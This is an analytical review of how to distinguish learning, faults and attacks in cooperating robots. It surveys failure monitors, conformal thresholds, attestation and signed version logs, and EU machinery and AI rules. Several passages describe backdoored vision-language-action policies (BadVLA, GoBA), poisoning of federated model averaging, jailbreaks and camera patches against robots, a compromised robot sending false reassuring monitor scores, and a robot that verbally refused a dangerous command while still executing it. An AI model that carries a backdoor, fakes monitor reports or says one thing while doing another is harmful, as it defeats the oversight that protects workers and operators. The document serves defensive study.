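Some researchers have tried to make detectors distinguish natural drift from drift caused by an attacker. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, study programs that learn from a continuous stream of data. They state that existing drift detectors can't make this distinction because they all assume that a change in the data reflects a real change in its source. An attacker can exploit this assumption by making a program adapt to a false change or by slowing its adaptation to a real one.

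Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector learns a compressed description of the current data and signals drift when it can no longer reconstruct new data well. They designed its training to limit the influence of corrupted examples, and report that it was highly robust in their experiments. It would not solve the carriers' problem, though, because their division groups faults with useful changes. They give a suddenly damaged sensor as an example of natural drift, to which the rest of the system should adapt, but a supervisor has to tell faults from useful changes to know when to call a mechanic.

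*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects teams of language-model agents by updating its picture of normal behaviour slowly and its picture of attacks quickly. It adjusts both speeds by measuring how far current messages are from recent normal ones, and how they compare with known attacks and known normal traffic. Over 100 rounds in which both attacks and normal behaviour changed, it outperformed fixed detectors and a simpler method of continual retraining. The researchers report that it caught most new types of attack, with few false alarms.

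Two of its assumptions would be hard to meet in a robot team. It assumes that normal behaviour changes gradually, but a software update can change a robot's behaviour suddenly. It also assumes that the part that learns about attacks can compare its verdicts with the correct answer after each round. A robot team seldom has that answer, because finding the cause of a deviation is the problem it is trying to solve.

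In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model by sending in what they have learned while keeping their data private. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes FLDetector, which predicts each client's next model from its earlier ones and flags the client if its actual models differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds. If robots were checked this way, a robot's policy could change every day without an alarm, as long as it changed in the expected way. But the same paper reports that existing detectors often mistake harmless clients for malicious ones, and a robot that makes a sudden discovery could be misjudged in the same way.

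*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes excluding a drifting client from a round of training, whether the drift comes from an attack, labelling errors or a change in the client's data. This makes sense when hundreds of clients remain, but two robots carrying a load together can't move it if one is excluded.

None of these attempts to handle drift involved robots, and no test on a robot team appears to have been published. Multiwalker would be a good place to start. In separate runs, researchers could let one walker keep learning, weaken a leg of another and hijack a third, then check whether any feature of the scores differs between the three cases.

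## Detecting failure from inside a robot's own learned controller

A partner that predicts a robot's next move can check the prediction only against moves the robot has made. A monitor inside the robot's controller can also measure the movements the robot has planned but not yet made, how much those plans vary, and the activations in its neural network as it turns camera images into actions.

Most of this research is on robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Some run vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The detectors estimate whether the robot is failing at its task, which is more useful than estimating whether its behaviour is unfamiliar, because a good adaptation is unfamiliar but succeeds. Published tests rarely involve a robot that has just learned a better method, so the nearest substitute is a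 test in which a robot succeeds in a setting its training did not include.

### Plans that contradict each other

Many learned policies plan again after only the first few movements of a sequence, so each plan overlaps in time with the one before. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel that uses this overlap. If the rear carrier plans to pass the forklift on the left, a moment later on the right, and then on the left again, it will probably hit the forklift.

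Sentinel detects failures without needing examples of them. At each step, it draws a batch of possible plans from the policy and measures how far this batch differs from the previous one over the period both cover. It compares batches because a policy with two good routes may pick either at random, so comparing single plans would cause false alarms. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

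In one test, two simulated mobile arms had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training, but in only 41% with boxes of other sizes. The table compares four kinds of evidence.

| What the detector uses | Failures caught, new sizes | Successes without an alarm, new sizes | Successes without an alarm, familiar sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance of the scene to earlier successes | 100% | 0% | 95% |
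| Variation among plans | 28% | 100% | 94% |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Video of the run, judged by a vision-language model | 69% | 95% | 89% |

The first detector flagged every success with an unfamiliar box, and a team has to avoid the same mistake with a new turn. The third detector made few such mistakes. A detector based on the policy's training loss did as well as the third here, but detectors of that kind did worse in a pushing task that allowed several good plans. In the pushing task, resemblance to earlier successes predicted the outcome fairly well because the policy happened to fail where the scene was unfamiliar. A detector's high score in one task can therefore depend on which unfamiliar situations the researchers chose.

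The consistency check doesn't reveal a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. When most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the task is progressing. Together they caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to help with a forklift. When a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones, after 9.6 seconds on average.

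### Setting the alarm on successful runs

Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from successful runs. In a simple case, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If a 20th successful run comes from the same policy under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

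In general, with n successful runs and a tolerated false alarm rate α, the engineer sorts the n highest scores from low to high and takes number

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 runs and a rate of 5%, this is the 96th. With only ten runs, as in the chair test, even the largest score guarantees no better than one false alarm in 11 successful runs.

The guarantee applies to whole runs, so at the 5% level a robot that completes 200 jobs a day could still raise ten false alarms daily. It doesn't limit missed failures, which Agia and colleagues point out would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones.

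A single threshold can also delay detection. Sentinel adds up a robot's inconsistency over a run, and its threshold is close to the highest total from a complete successful run. If a robot fails early, the alarm has to wait until the total climbs that high. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured this delay in a simulated task where an arm places a square nut on a rod. Sentinel's consistency check raised its alarm at step 352 on average, while successful runs took 151 steps.

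They replaced the fixed threshold with one that changes during the task. At each moment, the new threshold is the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin, set using a second group, for how far a successful run may rise above that average. Alarms then came at step 119 on average. They came sooner in all eight settings tested, but accuracy fell in three.

### Learning from successes alone

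The FAIL-Detect detector also needs no failure examples. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise that follows a bell curve. A new observation gets a high score if the network turns it into noise that is very improbable under that curve. This takes about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's consistency check, which draws 256 plans.

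The tests covered four simulated tasks and a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures use the best of several scores in each case, and an engineer could not know in advance which score that would be.

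Unfamiliar settings caused little trouble in simulation, where the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimetres during the run. In tests on the real robot, they either crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds from the familiar setting, most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every success as a failure. Recalibrating in the new setting helped, and took 17 successful runs for the crumpled towel.

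Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. This is reasonable for a carrier that jerks through a turn, since the next load may tip. But a detector calibrated this way could still reject a smooth new turn along with the jerky ones.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector designed to avoid raising alarms over harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only if the observations have been unfamiliar for a while and the policy's plans have also been uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how widely the plans scatter, but allows for several clear options. For example, if some plans pass the forklift clearly on the left and others clearly on the right, they count as fairly certain even though they differ a lot.

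The researchers tested FIPER in five simulated and real environments and report that it separates failures from harmless novelty better than earlier detectors. However, it raises no alarm when the policy is confidently wrong. If the carrier's policy fails to recognise a forklift and confidently plans a turn into it, only the first condition is met.

### Learning from failures as well

VLAs are constantly given new tasks, so treating novelty as failure would make them almost unusable. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on features from both successful and failed runs. These features come from the VLA's last layer and are the numbers the model computes just before it produces an action. *SAFE* reports that features from failing runs tend to gather in the same region even when the tasks differ. Each training run needs a label only for whether it failed, not for when it went wrong.

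In simulation, the better version of SAFE reached an AUROC of 78% on tasks it had not trained on. The best rival reached 74%, and FAIL-Detect's main score, adapted to use failures too, reached 71%. SAFE also came first on a real robot arm, and it adds less than a millisecond per step. But training and testing it on 13 real tasks required recording 390 failed runs, and few warehouses would let two carriers drop that many loads.

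Detectors published in 2026 differ mainly in what they measure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks for unlikely features in the last layer and for disagreement between successive plans. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses the model's internal activity to estimate how far the task has advanced, and compares this with the progress expected from successful demonstrations. Neither method needs failure examples. *Progress Probes P²* should detect a carrier that stalls, but a carrier that had learned to work faster would also depart from the expected progress.

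*ActProbe* (2026) uses only the size of the planned movements and how much they differ from the previous plan. It reports a 9% AUROC lead in early detection on unseen tasks. This could suit a team, because a robot could send its plans to a partner, which could run the check without access to the robot's network.

Some detectors are also designed to identify the type of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), three versions of such a detector identified the correct type in 54% to 57% of cases on a real robot doing familiar tasks, compared with 20% for guessing. On unfamiliar tasks, they were correct in only 13% to 22% of cases. A supervisor could not yet rely on these classifications to decide whether to call a mechanic.

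### How early the warning comes

SAFE says its detector can catch failures early in a run, possibly before they happen. ActProbe disputes this. It says SAFE's detector catches nothing until the failure occurs, while ActProbe's own detector gives warning before a person could see the problem.

Early alarms are hard to interpret because a false alarm looks like a correct prediction if the run later fails for another reason. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares a detector that uses all the activity in a layer with one that uses a smaller set of named features. In some simulated tasks, the full-layer detector raised its alarms sooner, but 29% to 38% of them came before the failure had begun, compared with 7% to 21% for the named-feature detector. Elsewhere in the study, two detectors caught 95% and 99% of failures, at a median of 25 and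 10 steps after the failure began, respectively. The evidence from a real robot is thin, with only 11 failed and 8 successful runs in one test.

*FailureSpot* (2026) scores its detector at each moment of a run. This seems a better test for robots that share a load, since a mistimed alarm could make one robot brake when the other doesn't expect it.

### After the policy changes

The conformal guarantee holds only if new runs are statistically like the ones used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings can all break this condition. A policy update can break it too. If an update slightly raises the scores of successful runs, so that 6 in 20 exceed the old threshold, the false alarm rate becomes 30%, even though the robot may be working better than before. If the update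 lowers scores instead, real failures may stay below the threshold and go undetected.

Retraining can change what a network's features represent, so the region where failures used to gather may no longer indicate failure. Detectors that use these features may therefore need more than a new threshold. SAFE, for example, might need new failed runs. A detector that compares plans avoids this problem, though it still needs a new threshold.

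Setting that threshold takes 19 successful runs, or 38 minutes at two minutes per job, compared with about a week for the 5,000 episodes needed to retrain a partner's predictor. But someone has to confirm that the runs succeeded and repeat the work after every update.

If a robot keeps learning, its threshold for detecting failure needs to be reset regularly. The scheme by Zhang and colleagues retrains the policy on an expert's interventions. The robot calls the expert when an internal score passes a threshold several times in a row. The policy refines random noise into a movement, and the score measures whether this process follows the course learned from demonstrations. Each round of training may change the policy's normal scores, but the published algorithm takes one threshold at the start and never resets it.

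*SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating on deliberately altered conditions makes a detector more robust. This would help with an update only if the alterations affect the detector's scores much as the update does.

### When the robot reports on itself

A partner usually gets these scores from the suspected robot itself. An intruder who controls that robot's computer can send a false, reassuring score. Planted code could also replace the policy's commands before they reach the wheels, so that the monitor checks a plan the robot never carries out. And a poisoned policy might produce sabotage through steady, consistent plans, so even an accurate score would look normal.

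Consider again the hundred flagged deviations (90 adaptations, 9 faults and 1 attack). Suppose the robot's own monitor reports trouble for 75% of the faults and 25% of the adaptations, which would give it roughly FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy. Suppose also that the attacker always makes the monitor report no trouble.

| The robot's report | Adaptations | Faults | Attacks | Share that are adaptations |
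|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble | 22.5 | 6.75 | 0 | 77% |
| All is well | 67.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 95% |

Most of the changes the monitor flags are still adaptations, because adaptations are so common. When it does not flag a change, a fault is less likely than before the check, but attacks make up 31% of the remaining faults and attacks, up from 10%.

No published test appears to cover a robot that falsifies such a report. *When Agents Go Rogue* uses internal network activity to find compromised team members, but it tests the detector on software agents, not robots.

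Engineers could make false reports harder to produce by running the monitor on separate hardware that the main computer cannot alter, or by requiring proof of which software is running. Besides making its own predictions, the partner can ask for the robot's plans in advance and compare them with the robot's actions. This would expose commands that somebody swapped after planning, but not a poisoned policy that makes the robot share a plan for a harmful turn and then follow it, unless the partner also checks where the turn leads.

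## Tracing who or what changed the robot

A front carrier that asks for its partner's plans still learns only about behaviour. A supervisor can also check the robot's provenance, meaning whether anyone changed it, when, and with whose permission. This check does not require judging the turn.

An adaptation is trusted if an authorised process made it and it keeps the robot safe and on task. Records can show only the first of these. They can also help separate the possible causes of a change, since a worn bearing, for example, leaves no entry in an update log.

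### From the training run to the running robot

Suppose the supplier trains a new turning policy for the carriers. The chain of evidence begins with a training record, which lists the data, the older model that training started from, the program and its settings, the test results, and the person who approved the release. The supplier ties this record to one particular file by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit fingerprint however large the model is. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different fingerprint.

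The supplier then digitally signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and every robot checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this file. The signature should also cover the version number, and the robot should refuse any version older than its current one. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

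Someone could still replace the file after installation, so secure start-up repeats the check every time the robot is switched on. A small program that nobody can alter, usually stored in the processor itself, checks the signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The learned policy usually loads last, as a data file, and the checks don't cover it unless engineers extend them. Otherwise, the robot can pass every check and then load a policy that an intruder has swapped in.

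All of this protects the robot itself, but its partner has no way of knowing that the checks took place. Attestation is a cryptographic proof, given by a device, of which software it is running. In a typical design, a security chip keeps a register that starts at zero. Before each program or file i loads, the robot computes its hash h_i, and the chip updates the register:

r_i = H(r_{i−1} ‖ h_i)

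Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the trace of its own loading. The partner sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. The random number stops a tampered robot from replaying an answer it gave before the tampering. The partner then looks up that register value in the supplier's list of approved values.

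The last link is a version log, which records when each version was installed and who authorised it. Without the log, the partner would know what the robot is running now but not whether it was running something else yesterday. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, anyone who edits an old entry has to rewrite all the later ones, and a copy kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

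### The left turn with and without a record

A small security chip can take a large fraction of a second to sign an attestation, and the carriers have only half a second to react to the forklift. They should therefore exchange attestations when they pick up the load. When the rear carrier swings left, the front one already has a record of which version its partner started up with.

Suppose version 12 replaced version 11 at two in the morning. The signature is valid, the attestation confirms that version 12 is running, and the training record lists tighter turns under load among the intended changes. The update then matches the observed turn in both its timing and the behaviour it was meant to change. If version 12 had only changed how the robot docks with its charger, the timing alone would be weak evidence that the update caused the turn, because a bearing can start to fail on the day of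 an unrelated update.

In the earlier example of a hundred flagged deviations, 13.75 cases had no matching record. Attestation can divide these further by checking whether the running software still exactly matches a signed version. The table's numbers are again invented, on the assumption that all the unrecorded adaptations came from learning on the job, which changes the policy file.

| Cause | No matching record | Software is as signed | Software differs |
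|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Fault | 8.55 | 8.50 | 0.05 |
| Attack | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 13.75 | 8.80 | 4.95 |

If a robot's software still matches its signed version, the cause is a fault in about 97% of cases, so calling a mechanic is reasonable. If the software differs, 91% of cases are harmless learning and 8% are attacks, so a supervisor who treats every difference as sabotage will usually be wrong.

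More thorough record-keeping would make a missing record stronger evidence of an attack. If the robots logged 90% of what they learned on the job, only 0.45 unexplained adaptations would remain in the last column, and attacks would make up 44% of that column.

### Poisoned before it was signed

A signature can't show whether the model was sound when the supplier signed it. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) reviews several attacks that corrupt a model during training. VicOne, which sells security tools for robots, sponsored the article, so its choice of examples warrants some caution, but the attacks come from published research.

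In 2017, BadNets showed that an image classifier could work normally until a small pattern appeared, and then mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. BadVLA, from 2025, used a similar attack on vision-language-action models. The robot strayed from its course when the trigger was present, and otherwise performed its tasks largely as before. GoBA, also from 2025, used ordinary objects such as a coffee mug as triggers, and reported that the attack succeeded 97% of the time with no loss of performance on clean inputs.

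BadVLA's backdoor also survived fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. A warehouse that buys a general model and fine-tunes it on its own recordings could therefore inherit a backdoor from the seller, even if it keeps a perfect record of its own training. The training record needs to cover the purchased model and the data used to train it.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one scene out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random scenes has less than a 10% chance of including it. VicOne recommends simulating manipulated inputs before deployment, which should help with the kinds of trigger testers think to try. The article gives no figures for how many backdoors such tests find.

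Training records are more useful once someone has discovered poisoned data. If a set of recordings turns out to be corrupt, engineers can use the training records to find which models learned from it, and the version logs to find which robots are running those models. They can then withdraw the affected versions and leave the rest of the fleet alone.

### Poison from inside the fleet

BadVLA and GoBA concern the training of one model. A fleet that pools what its robots learn is exposed in another way, because every robot contributes to everyone's next policy. In the simplest form of federated learning, a server adds the average of the robots' proposed changes to the shared model:

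w_new = w + (1/n) · Σ u_i

where w is the list of numbers that make up the model, n is the number of robots, and u_i is the change that robot i proposes.

Suppose 20 warehouse robots average their model changes every night, and an honest change has a length of about 1. An attacker who controls one robot can send a change of length 40 in a harmful direction. Averaging divides that change by 20, so it moves the model by 2 in a single night, on top of the honest robots' contributions.

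The server can limit this by shrinking any change longer than 1.5 to that length. The attacker can then move the model by at most 0.075 per night and needs 27 nights to get as far. The attack may still work, unless the honest robots' learning pulls the model back in the meantime.

Another defence is to take the median of the proposed values for each number in the model. One extreme value among 20 barely affects a median, so a single attacker has little influence. A single robot that has found a better route past the loading bay also has little influence, because its contribution differs from the other 19 too. This builds the lone-innovator error from the comparison of teammates into the training. These sums illustrate how the attack and the defences work, but real policies may respond less neatly, because a small change in a model's numbers can sometimes have a large effect on its behaviour.

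Signatures don't prevent any of this. The hijacked robot belongs to the fleet and signs its contribution with a valid key, and the server then signs the poisoned result. Signatures do make each contribution traceable. If the server stores the contributions and engineers later find that robot 7 was hijacked, they can rebuild the model without what robot 7 sent. But storing them conflicts with some privacy methods, which work by hiding individual contributions from the server.

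### Learning after the signature

A robot that learns on the job changes its own policy after the supplier has signed it, so the policy's hash no longer matches the signed version. Attestation can't show whether the approved learning program or an intruder made the change.

One remedy is to sign the learning program and have the robot log every learning step. Each entry would contain hashes of the policy before the step, the data it learned from, and the policy afterwards. An auditor with the data could then repeat the step and check that it produces the same policy. The calculation must be exactly repeatable, which takes some care because many processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and this slightly changes the rounding.

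A successful replay proves that the approved program produced the new policy from that data, but not that nobody manipulated the data. Somebody who keeps placing boxes on the right-hand side of an aisle could teach the rear carrier to swing left there without touching its software. The log would record only authorised steps, so someone would have to check the new turn to know whether it is safe.

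It is simpler to let the robot train a separate copy of its policy and install that copy at intervals, as suggested earlier for testing gradual change. Each installation can then have its own test results, signature and log entry, and the partner has to recognise only one new version a week. Between installations, the robot's running policy should match its signed version exactly, so any difference is much stronger evidence of tampering.

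### When the software is intact

An attacker may be able to change a robot's behavior without changing its software. The Robot Report describes RoboPAIR, a 2024 demonstration in which carefully worded instructions led robots controlled by language models to move unsafely. In VLAttack, a printed patch within view of the camera reduced a model's task success to zero. In FreezeVLA, a single image stopped a robot from responding to later instructions.

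In all three cases, an attestation would correctly report approved software. If someone put such a patch on the forklift, the rear carrier's version log would show nothing unusual, and the supervisor might call a mechanic. This is one reason the table above lists some attacks in the column for software that is as signed.

Records of the robot's inputs can close part of this gap. If each person or program signs the instructions it sends, the supervisor can see where a strange command came from. Camera images are unsigned, but the robot can save those from just before the turn so that someone can later look for a patch. The front carrier might also compare its own view of the forklift with the other robot's. That comparison is weaker if both robots run the same model, since the same patch could mislead both.

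The log should also include the commands sent to the motors. In several BadRobot tests, a robot refused a dangerous command in words while its motion controller carried it out. A log of the conversation alone would have recorded only the refusal.

### The Unitree Bluetooth flaw

These records are trustworthy only if an intruder can't rewrite them. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a set of Bluetooth weaknesses, called UniPwn, in four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to The Robot Report, the encryption keys were written into the software, and an attacker could bypass the identity checks and then run commands with full control of the robot's computer. A compromised robot could also search for others nearby, so the attack could in principle spread through a fleet.

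An intruder with that much control could probably edit an ordinary log file or make the robot report any version number. A log kept only on the robot's main computer is therefore poor evidence after a successful attack. The robots should copy each new entry to another machine as they write it. The key for attestation should stay inside a separate chip so that an intruder can't copy it. Each robot also needs its own key, because if all the robots share one, anyone who extracts it could forge messages from the rear carrier.

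Even a good security chip can miss later changes, because its register describes the files that the robot loaded, usually at start-up. If an intruder breaks in over Bluetooth an hour later and alters the policy in memory, the register may keep its approved value until the next restart. Restarting before an important job helps against changes made only in memory, but the same weakness would let the intruder back in until somebody repairs it.

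A fleet-wide attack would also corrupt most of the robots, making comparison with teammates unreliable. Attestation with a separate key for each robot would still work, because it compares each robot with a signed version rather than with its teammates.

### Evidence that European law will require

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will make some of these records compulsory in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the machinery directive. It covers most industrial robots but exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, including many experimental robots.

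Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, on protection against corruption, comes closest to a provenance rule. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software and of any change to the software or its configuration. Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation, which seems to cover weaknesses like the one in the Unitree robots.

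The section doesn't prescribe signatures, secure start-up or attestation. A manufacturer could perhaps comply with a plain list of versions and an ordinary log, if other measures protect adequately against corruption. It is unclear whether a policy that updates itself counts as a modification of the software, so a cautious manufacturer would log such updates.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, adds requirements for how long records are kept and for what a learning machine may do.

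| Matter | Requirement in section 1.2.1 |
|---|---|
| Interventions and versions of safety software | The control system must allow a tracing log for five years after each upload |
| Decisions by software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | The control system must allow recording, with the data kept for one year |
| Changes that the machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while learning | The design must prevent those that could lead to hazardous situations |
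| Actions of a self-evolving machine | They must stay within its defined task and movement space |
| Correction | It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe |
| Attacks | The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts, where the circumstances and risks call for it |

The regulation uses "self-evolving" to describe behaviour or logic that changes as the machine operates. The new left turn would be acceptable under these rules if it stayed within the carrier's defined space and couldn't create a hazard.

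The two logging rules serve a narrower purpose than the supervisor's. The logs are kept only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the rules don't give a partner robot access to them during a job. The five-year log also covers only safety software. If the supplier treats the turning policy as ordinary software and a separate braking monitor as the safety software, the log could omit the update that explains the turn. The evidence under section 1.1.9 is described more broadly and would be more useful here.

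Two general provisions are relevant to teams of learning robots. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. It must also cover risks from the interaction of machines that work together as an integral whole. Two robots carrying one load would plausibly qualify as such a whole, though someone would then have to act as the manufacturer of the pair.

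### The AI Act and the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. It also requires measures, where the risks justify them, against attacks on training data and pre-trained components.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of the carriers might declare that they will learn turns with a radius of 1.5 to 2 metres. Learning to turn at 1.6 metres would then need no new assessment, but a 1-metre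 turn could need one if it affected compliance with the Act.

In July 2026, however, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's technical duties for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

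| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment is in force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies and the old directive ends |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as some systems for managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI in the products still directly covered, and the matching rules for machinery should apply by this date |

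According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the practical benefit is that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that machinery will go up to two years without equivalent AI-specific duties on matters such as data governance, cybersecurity and quality management. It adds that the Commission has already launched a proposal to fill the gap.

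The objection is partly right. The Machinery Regulation already limits self-evolving behaviour and requires protection against malicious attempts, so learning robots will not be unregulated in 2027. But its sections on corruption and control systems have no specific rule about poisoned training data, where signatures and attestation help least. The delay matters less than it may seem, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for products to August 2028. If the Commission finishes on time, the duties for machinery will start no later than they would have under the Act.

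The required transfer covers the part of the AI Act that includes Article 15, so machinery should eventually get rules on feedback loops and poisoning. The transfer doesn't include Article 43, with its exemption for changes determined in advance, but the Machinery Regulation has a partly similar rule. A change made after sale is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures. Under either law, a supplier benefits from writing down in advance how a robot may change, and the same document would help a partner or a supervisor recognise the change.

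### Whether the old directive barred learning

The RoboSAPIENS project started from a much stricter reading of the law, as a ban on learned elements in robot control systems. Larsen and colleagues attribute this ban to one requirement in the machinery directive, which remains in force until January 2027, but they don't identify the requirement. They may mean the clause that a machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this could lead to a hazardous situation. But a policy that the supplier trained and then froze doesn't change, so that clause wouldn't ban it. The ban is therefore best treated as the researchers' interpretation of the directive.

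The new regulation sets conditions for self-evolving machines and for their learning phase, so it clearly doesn't ban them. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. Two of them involve self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, but only where the learning part ensures a safety function.

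This distinction could suit RoboSAPIENS, which aims to let robots adapt without being recertified each time and already keeps neural networks out of its Legitimate step. If the learned planner only proposes turns and a conventional program ensures safety, the robot might not fall into either of those categories. An assessor would still have to agree that the planner has no safety function, which may be hard to argue when two robots carry a load that tips if one turns too early.

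## Separating faults from attacks

Suppose the supervisor of the two carriers has ruled out adaptation. Nobody has updated the rear carrier and it has learned nothing new on the job, yet it keeps swinging left. In the earlier example, 90 of the hundred flagged deviations were adaptations, nine were faults and one was an attack. With the adaptations removed, a supervisor who always calls a mechanic will be right nine times out of ten.

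The tenth case matters because an attack calls for a different response than a fault does. A faulty robot needs a repair, and the rest of the team can usually carry on. A robot under attack has to be cut off from the others, and someone has to check whether the intruder has reached them too. Repairing the attacked robot, for example by changing a bearing, doesn't close the intruder's way in. Maintenance routines tend to assume a fault. Polenghi, Cattaneo and Macchi (2023), who tested fault detection on a seven-joint robot arm, describe the usual practice, in which software alerts the operator that the arm is deviating from its normal path and the operator calls technicians to investigate.

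*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled machines, points out that an attack can work by deliberately causing a fault, which makes faults and attacks hard to tell apart.

For example, an intruder might weaken the setting that controls how firmly the left wheel's motor corrects its speed. Under a heavy load that wheel would lag, and the carrier would pull left as if it had a worn bearing. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on industrial robots, cites experiments in which altered control settings significantly affected a robot's accuracy while standard monitoring missed the change. An attacker who weakened the setting a little every day could also imitate gradual wear.

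### Diagnostic manoeuvres

One way to find a faulty part is to have the robot try a movement it can make only if that part works. In *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) had simulated robots test one another this way. Each robot describes its own behaviour with six yes/no features, such as whether it is moving at more than 80% of top speed, and a neighbour describes the same robot from outside. If the two descriptions disagree in at least 88% of 29 successive observations, which take about three seconds, the neighbour approaches and starts a series of tests.

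| Test | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour tells the robot to stop | It gives no answer and keeps moving | The software has hung |
| The same request | It gives no answer and stands still | Power failure |
| The two robots stand close together | It detects no neighbours | Complete sensor failure |
| Spin on each wheel in turn | It can't do one or both spins | Complete motor failure |
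| Drive straight ahead | It drives in a curve | Partial motor failure |
| Turn a full circle while acknowledging the neighbour | It loses the neighbour for part of the turn | Partial sensor failure |

The tests check for the most disabling faults first because a robot without power would fail all the later ones. After a diagnosis, the system restarts the robot or replaces the part, which the researchers could only simulate. If the two descriptions then agree, the swarm stores the pattern of behaviour that went with the fault. When a later fault resembles a stored one, the robots skip the tests and go straight to the repair.

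In swarms of 10 to 160 robots, the system diagnosed 68% to 76% of faults from memory, without the manoeuvres, and 3% to 5% of such attempts failed. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the manoeuvres, but the swarms seldom had to shut down a robot they could not repair. In a typical simulated hour, swarms of up to 90 robots shut down none for this reason, and swarms of 160 shut down one. No robot had two faults at once, a case that would make the tests harder to interpret.

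O'Keeffe's 2025 model, which compares robots with their teammates, diagnoses faults without special manoeuvres. It keeps separate recordings for motors and sensors, so a correct alarm always shows whether the motors or the sensors are worn. To tell whether the left motor, the right motor or both are worn, it finds the most similar recording in a labelled library. In simulation, 79% of these diagnoses were correct, 12% were wrong, and 9% were for robots with no fault. Excluding false alarms, 87% were correct. But both motors were worn in 75% of all detections, so a program that always answered "both" might have been almost as accurate. This comparison is rough because the model gave no diagnosis when it found no matching recording.

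Neither system can diagnose an attack. If a hijacked robot ignored the request to stop, the swarm would diagnose hung software and restart the robot. If a carrier had planted code that acted only when it had a heavy load and met an obstacle, it would pass all six tests, and the 2018 system would treat the alarm as false and send the carrier back to work. The sensor tests also depend on the robot's own reports about its surroundings, which an intruder could falsify. The motor tests are harder to fake because the neighbour observes the robot's movement directly.

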